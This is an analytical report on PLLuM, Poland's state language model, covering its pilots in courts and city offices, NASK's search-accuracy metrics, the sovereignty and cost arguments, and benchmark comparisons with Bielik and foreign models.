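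In October the Supreme Administrative Court, Poland's highest court for disputes with public authorities, joined the tests. Dobreprogramy's *PLLuM w NSA. Pilotaż asystenta AI dla sędziów* (2026) reports that 30 court staff would try the assistant first, and that a judge would have to check and approve every document the assistant prepared. In return, the court will give NASK rulings from its central database to improve the tools. The court's president wants to develop the software into an assistant for administrative judges, with functions directly connected to deciding cases. In August Standerski had said that courts should use AI for time-consuming work such as transcripts and anonymisation, and not for judging. The two positions may be compatible if the new functions are limited to research and handling files, but the court has not yet said what those functions will be.

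The court pilot is the latest publicly known step in the roll-out. By early December there was no confirmation that the Chancellery, the Senate or the Prokuratoria was using the assistant, or that NASK had finished the letter-drafting module. Offices can test software without announcing it, so the lack of news does not show that the plans have failed.

### Measuring the legal search

Rzeczpospolita asked NASK what share of the legal assistant's answers was correct, which errors were most common, and what standard the system had to meet before officials could use it. NASK replied with a description of its method. It scores the search and the written answers separately, and its measures for the search include Recall@k and Precision@k, where k is the number of results that it examines:

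Recall@k = relevant texts among the first k results / all relevant texts

Precision@k = relevant texts among the first k results / k

For example, if four legal texts are relevant to a question and three of them are among the first five results, Recall@5 is 3/4, or 75 per cent, and Precision@5 is 3/5, or 60 per cent. If the system instead shows ten results, with all four relevant texts and six irrelevant ones, recall rises to 100 per cent and precision falls to 40 per cent.

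Recall is especially important in legal work, since a single missing exception can reverse the answer. To calculate it, lawyers must first identify every text relevant to each test question, which takes a lot of work. NASK also measures how near the top of the search results the useful texts appear. It checks whether the written answers agree with the law, whether their citations are correct, and whether the sources support them.

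This is a reasonable method, but NASK had apparently published no results from it by early December. In August, Standerski described a simpler test in which the assistant writes two or three answers to a legal problem and testers choose the one closest to the actual law. This helps developers improve the system but does not measure how often the assistant is right, because the closest answer can still be wrong.

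### Responsibility for signed documents

Under the ministry's rule, the official who signs a document is responsible for it, regardless of who or what drafted it. Standerski said a signature means the official has read and analysed the text and accepted responsibility for it. The assistant will not make decisions on its own. The ministry has promised guidelines on how to check drafts.

Under the rule, citizens can hold a person to account, and an office cannot blame its software for a bad decision. The rule also suits the repetitive letters the ministry plans to write with the drafting module, because an official who has handled hundreds of similar cases knows what the letter should contain and can check a short draft quickly.

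Legal research is harder to check. Citations help an official verify the texts that the assistant found, but do not show whether it missed any. To be sure, the official would have to repeat the search and lose much of the time saved. Someone who asks the assistant because they do not know the law would also struggle to notice that a text is missing.

The number of drafts is another difficulty. Suppose that an official receives 40 drafts a day and that 5 per cent contain a serious mistake. The official has to find two bad letters among 38 good ones every day, and will probably read less carefully as the good ones accumulate. *ChatGPT to zmora polskich urzędów. Zalaliśmy je pismami i skargami* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that Polish officials can already spend hours checking complaints and applications that members of the public write in seconds with chatbots.

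The signature rule therefore settles who is to blame for a mistake, but it cannot ensure that someone will catch it. To catch mistakes, officials need enough time to check and information on how often and in what way each module fails. NASK has not yet published that information.

Clear procedures would be useful even without PLLuM. In October and November 2025, NASK surveyed 6,093 employees of central and local government offices. *Sztuczna inteligencja w urzędzie* (Siudem, 2026) reports that almost half had used generative AI for work, and that most said unclear law and a lack of internal procedures were making it harder to introduce AI. A guide for officials on gov.pl, from early 2026, covers common mistakes, how to handle data safely, and when to avoid AI tools.

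### Local government and AI HUB

Częstochowa signed an agreement with the ministry in August 2025 to test PLLuM for writing letters, analysing residents' enquiries and summarising long documents. Notes from Poland (2025) described it as the first Polish city to use the model.

Others have followed, although accounts of what they do vary. In Gdynia, PLLuM handles enquiries from residents according to Rzeczpospolita, and searches the city's public information bulletin according to Tokarz, though these could be the same service. Tokarz reports that Łódź uses the model to analyse internal documents and that Poznań is testing it in the city's contact office, whereas Rzeczpospolita says only that both cities have introduced it. The newspaper also reports that the seaside town of Międzyzdroje uses PLLuM to analyse documents and extract data from them, and that the Lubusz provincial government uses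 it for internal work. Neither source gives user numbers or results. The extent of PLLuM's use is unknown, because anyone can download the open models without telling the developers.

Small offices rarely have the staff to build such systems. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji wants to help them through AI HUB, which began as a website with news and advice about AI. In its 2025 slides, the ministry planned to add training for officials, step-by-step guides to introducing AI, and open-source products, such as a chatbot, that smaller offices could install. PLLuM was to be the basis for products that many offices could share, and AI HUB was to take over the roll-out to more offices after HIVE AI's first pilots.

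In June 2026 the ministry submitted a project called "AI HUB for public administration" to the government's Committee for Digital Affairs. Bis-Płaza (2026), the committee's secretary, announced a positive opinion on 26 June. The committee's IT architecture advisers had also supported the project, but recommended changes and additions at a later stage. The opinion concerns the project's outline and does not mention a budget, a timetable or PLLuM.

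## The case for a Polish state model and the evidence on it

Supporters of PLLuM give four main reasons for the state to pay for its own language models: control of data and supply, knowledge of Polish language and culture, lawful and transparent training data, and the skills that Polish researchers gain. Anyone can now download capable foreign models for free, so the useful test of each reason is whether a Polish model offers something those models don't.

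### Control of data and supply

When the government launched PLLuM in February 2025, Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski called it a trusted model meant to strengthen Poland's digital sovereignty. According to Radio Kielce, he said that everyone would go astray if Poland relied only on American companies. NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, argued in Rzeczpospolita's *Radosław Nielek* (2026) that Poland's control of the model guarantees its safety. Cyfronet's director, Marek Magryś, gave a more practical reason in an interview with Rotkiewicz (2026), *Po co Polsce własny model AI?* He said that a Polish company can run PLLuM or Bielik in its own server room, but loses control of data it sends to a cloud service.

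In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users of American AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar the American company Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). In response, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone late on Friday 12 June. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls and that Fable 5 was available worldwide again, according to a later report by Fortune (2026). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

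A Polish office that depended on Fable would have lost it for two and a half weeks, even if the office had followed the rules carefully, while a model on its own server would have kept working. But PLLuM could have replaced Fable only for tasks that PLLuM does well, which do not include some of NASK's most important work.

NASK itself uses a restricted American model for cybersecurity. Rzeczpospolita's *Polska wychodzi na prowadzenie w „cyber-wyścigu” zbrojeń. Zyskaliśmy nową broń* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had given the institute access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, with White House consent. NASK's staff use it to analyse malicious software and to look for weaknesses in the systems of public offices and companies. Marcin Dudek, head of NASK's CERT Polska team, said its experts "absolutely need" such tools to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The European Commission had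 tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's comparable models.

This is consistent with building PLLuM, which HIVE AI designed for letters, summaries and questions about public services. NASK would be doing its job badly if it refused a better security tool. But it limits the sovereignty claim, because security is one of the areas where losing access to a model would hurt most, and there Poland relies on a foreign government's approval and PLLuM is no substitute.

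PLLuM also depends on foreign companies for its base models. These companies could stop publishing new models, and the Polish models would then gradually fall behind, though the companies cannot remotely disable copies that HIVE AI already has. In April 2026 the University of Łódź announced work on another PLLuM variant, based on Granite 4.0 from the American company IBM. According to the university's *The Next Step in the Development of the Polish Language Model PLLuM* (2026), IBM provides the underlying model and technology, and the Polish researchers develop the model's command of Polish.

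An office gets the same protection from any open-weight model it runs itself. A model from Google or the Chinese company Alibaba can run on a server in Warsaw without sending documents abroad. In *PUMA* (2026), Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues recommend the versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with around 30 billion parameters for processing documents on local machines. They work at OPI, a member of HIVE AI.

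The control argument is therefore mainly an argument for open weights, Polish servers and people who know how to run them. Polish developers have an extra advantage with PLLuM because they know what data they used in the later stages of training and can repeat or change that training, but they could also train a newer foreign model in the same way. PLLuM does not completely remove the risk of hidden or unwanted behaviour, because its training starts from a foreign model's parameters and may leave some of that behaviour in place.

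### Polish language and culture

The second argument is that models trained mostly on English text know too little about Poland. Magryś gave Polityka the example of Silesian dumplings being confused with gnocchi. The best-known test of such knowledge, the Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency benchmark (PLCC), has 600 questions on history, geography, traditions, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary.

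In early 2025 a ministry slide on gov.pl gave PLLuM-8x7B-nc-chat a score of 68 on PLCC, against 67 for GPT-4 Turbo. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, and better models were already available. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models*, which introduced the test in March 2025, reported that the best models answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly and that commercial models did significantly better than open ones. It also found that some small models trained for Polish, such as Bielik, matched much larger multilingual models.

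The gap at the top has since grown. Most of the scores below come from *Polish, measured honestly* (2026) on CodeSOTA, a website that collects test results, as of May 2026. The GPT-4 Turbo score is from the ministry's slide, and the newer Bielik score is from the model's technical paper, *Bielik 11B v3* (2026).

| Model | PLCC score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 95.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.17 |
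| Bielik 11B v3.0 | 71.83 |
| PLLuM-8x7B-nc-chat | 68.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 |
| Bielik 2.3 | 62.17 |
| PLLuM-12B-nc-chat | 59.5 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro got about 25 of the 600 questions wrong, and the best PLLuM model on the list got about 191 wrong. That PLLuM model dates from 2024, and CodeSOTA has no PLCC result for the newest PLLuM models. It lists whole-number scores for some PLLuM models from 2025, but these may cover a single category. For example, its main table gives PLLuM-12B-nc-chat a score of 41, but its page for the model shows that 41 is the grammar score and the average is 59.5.

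The low grammar score is surprising because the University of Łódź praises the model's handling of inflection and complex syntax. However, answering questions about correct usage may be harder than writing a correct letter, and the test does not measure how natural a model's prose is. PLCC also does not show how well a model would work in a public office, where an assistant that answers from official documents needs to understand complicated paragraphs but does not need to remember who painted a picture. CPTU-Bench, another test in CodeSOTA's collection, measures understanding of complex Polish texts. In May 2026, a Qwen model with only 27 billion parameters ranked first on it, and no Polish model was in the top ten.

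### Images and documents

OPI's researchers have also built a harder test called PUMA, published in August 2026. It has 900 tasks, 300 each for images, sound and documents. In one task the model has to identify traditional soups from photographs, and in another it has to transcribe a stained, handwritten recipe. The model gets either one point or none for each task. To pass at reading text from a page, for instance, it must score at least 90 per cent for accuracy.

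Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall result, 79.7 per cent. Dadas and colleagues tested two Polish models, one made from PLLuM and one from Bielik, but only on the 600 tasks without sound. The table gives the average for the three categories in each group, calculated from their results.

| Model | Images | Documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.3 | 68.3 | 53.3 |
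| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.3 | 45.0 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM-12b-nc | 16.0 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| LLaVA-Bielik-11b-v2.6 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 7.0 |

The test therefore included PLLuM, but only in an experimental form. Grzegorz Statkiewicz and colleagues used LLaVA, a method for connecting a language model to a component that processes images. Dadas and colleagues call this work one of the first attempts to train such models for Polish. The resulting model is not one of the PLLuM models that the ministry had published by June, and its performance is not evidence about the text models in the assistants. NASK's unreleased image model may do much better.

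On photographs and pictures that required knowledge of Poland, the PLLuM model scored higher than Qwen3.5 9B, and much higher than InternVL3.5 14B, a foreign model of similar size, which averaged 4.3. Polish training may well have helped, as it seems to have helped small models on PLCC. But on documents, the PLLuM model failed almost completely. Strict marking does not explain the failure, because even with partial credit the model scored only 25 per cent for reading text, against 92 per cent for Gemma 4 31B.

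For an office that wants to process scanned letters and forms, the document results matter most, and they currently strongly favour Gemma or Qwen. Nielek has said that the image version of PLLuM will analyse scans and answer questions about them, but it will have to be far better than the earlier experiment to be worth using for this.

In *Benchmark PUMA*, Wilkowski (2026) asks whether Poland should develop specialised models for administration, research and cultural heritage instead of general ones. He concludes from the test that tuning a model to Polish culture is not enough. NASK's small guard model based on HerBERT supports his suggestion, since it handled distorted Polish text better than much larger models. A public office would still need a general model for letters and conversation, but the state might not have to train it.

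### Transparency and lawful data

The ministry said in 2025 that the consortium had obtained its training data ethically and lawfully. Piotr Pęzik, who leads the PLLuM team in Łódź, sees this as part of sovereignty. He told the University of Lodz that Poland "must have control over the data and principles" behind the model if it is to strengthen the public and private sectors.

Outsiders can download the open models, test them and train them further. Kocoń and colleagues describe the method at length, including failed experiments. HIVE AI has also published the training-data summary that the AI Act requires and updated it on 11 May 2026. However, AIAL, which grades such summaries for completeness and usefulness, had not yet assessed it.

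In May 2026 the Hugging Face page of the Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs listed no public datasets. Copyright prevents the ministry from publishing books and newspaper articles, and real conversations with users could contain personal information, but it is less clear why the instructions that the consortium's own staff wrote are missing. Without the data, other researchers cannot settle even simple questions, such as how many human preferences the first project collected. The ministry's slides give a figure of 130,000, while the detailed description by Kocoń and colleagues covers 57,374 pairs.

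Outsiders also have to take HIVE AI's claims about quality largely on trust. In the model card for its newest models, HIVE AI claims top scores on tests for public administration and better results than other models on Polish tasks, but it gives no figures and does not name the other models. These tests would be more relevant to the government's needs than PLCC or PUMA, so publishing the scores would strengthen the case for a Polish state model more than another statement about sovereignty would.

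A bigger problem is that Polish control covers only the last part of the training. Meta, Mistral and Google trained the base models on far more text, which they have not published. Even if HIVE AI is careful about every Polish document it adds, it may still not know whether the base models' training text was lawful. The same applies to the synthetic instructions it took from Mixtral and DeepSeek V3. Handwritten examples make up only about 43 per cent of the instructions that HIVE AI lists for the newest models, although Nielek and the University of Łódź stress that PLLuM relies mainly on handmade data.

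PLLuM is therefore much more open than a closed commercial chatbot, and in some cases its developers seem to have taken copyright more seriously than the law required. But a fully transparent model would need a base model with published training data, or one trained from scratch in Poland. The 2024 team tried to train its own base model but found it did not have enough text.

### Skills and cost

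Nielek considers the skills Polish scientists gain to be as important as control of the model. Pęzik said the work was teaching his team the scientific and practical foundations of the technology. The main PLLuM paper has about 100 authors, and researchers from the project have gone on to produce guard models and tests, which is some evidence of these gains. Some of the test results above come from this group. The developers of PLCC also co-wrote the PLLuM paper, and they have published unflattering results for their own models.

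The state could have built many of these skills without releasing a family of general models, because researchers also learn from building search systems, testing foreign models and adapting them for particular tasks. However, someone who has carried out every stage of training probably understands a model's weaknesses better than someone who has only used it. That experience would also make it easier for Poland to train new models if foreign companies stopped releasing weights. This benefit depends on keeping the team together, which is hard with grants that last less than a year.

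The ministry has spent modestly so far, budgeting PLN 33.5 million for the two projects in 2024 and 2025. By June 2026 it had 37 models on Hugging Face, many of them versions of the same model. The money also paid for the data used to build the models and for early work on the two assistants. Magryś said that neither Poland nor Europe has the money to build models as large and versatile as the American and Chinese ones. He compared PLLuM and Bielik to forklift trucks and the American models to container ships, because both can move a ream of paper but serve different purposes.

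The forklift comparison is fair if PLLuM does its job well. Its real competitor is a small foreign model, which also runs on an office's own machines and is free to download. PLLuM 8B clearly beat Llama 3.1 8B in the consortium's first test of answers about public services, which suggests that the Polish training was worth paying for at the time, at least for the small model. Google and Alibaba have since released far better small models, and HIVE AI has not published a comparison with them on the same task. If Gemma 4 now does as well as PLLuM without any Polish training, the ministry should spend the money on search, testing and up-to-date official texts instead.

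Nielek told Rzeczpospolita that for ordinary interactions, careful tuning and deployment increasingly matter more than how advanced the model is. He is probably right, but his point weakens the case for training a separate model as much as it strengthens it. The ministry has not said how much it will spend on PLLuM in the coming years. In April 2026 it was still waiting for the government to adopt the national AI policy to 2030 before deciding.

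### PLLuM and Bielik

Poland also supports the Bielik models from SpeakLeash and Cyfronet. The latest version, 3.1, dates from November 2026. Magryś's reasons for having small Polish models apply equally to Bielik and PLLuM, so they do not explain why the country needs both.

The PLCC results do not settle whether PLLuM or Bielik is better. PLLuM-8x7B-nc-chat scored higher than Bielik 2.3, but Bielik 11B v3.0 later overtook it with far fewer parameters. Companies and offices can use this Bielik model freely under the Apache 2.0 licence, while the PLLuM model is for non-commercial use only. The newest PLLuM models may have closed the gap, but they have no published PLCC score.

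PLLuM has some features that a government might reasonably want to pay for. The ministry owns the results, and the developers trained the models to answer from official documents and decline when those documents don't contain the answer. The family also includes a 70B model, several times the size of the largest Bielik. An office could still use Bielik, though, and SpeakLeash could add similar training to its own models.

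A better reason to keep both is that the teams can check each other's work. Bielik's developers, for instance, showed that NASK's guard model raises many false alarms, which NASK's own test was unlikely to reveal. With only one Polish team, officials would have had to rely on that test or on foreign researchers with little interest in Polish.

The drawback is that two fairly small teams both collect Polish text, write instructions and train models on the same supercomputer. They could avoid some of this duplication by sharing data and tests while still building separate models. The instructions and preferences that HIVE AI has paid people to write would be a good place to start.
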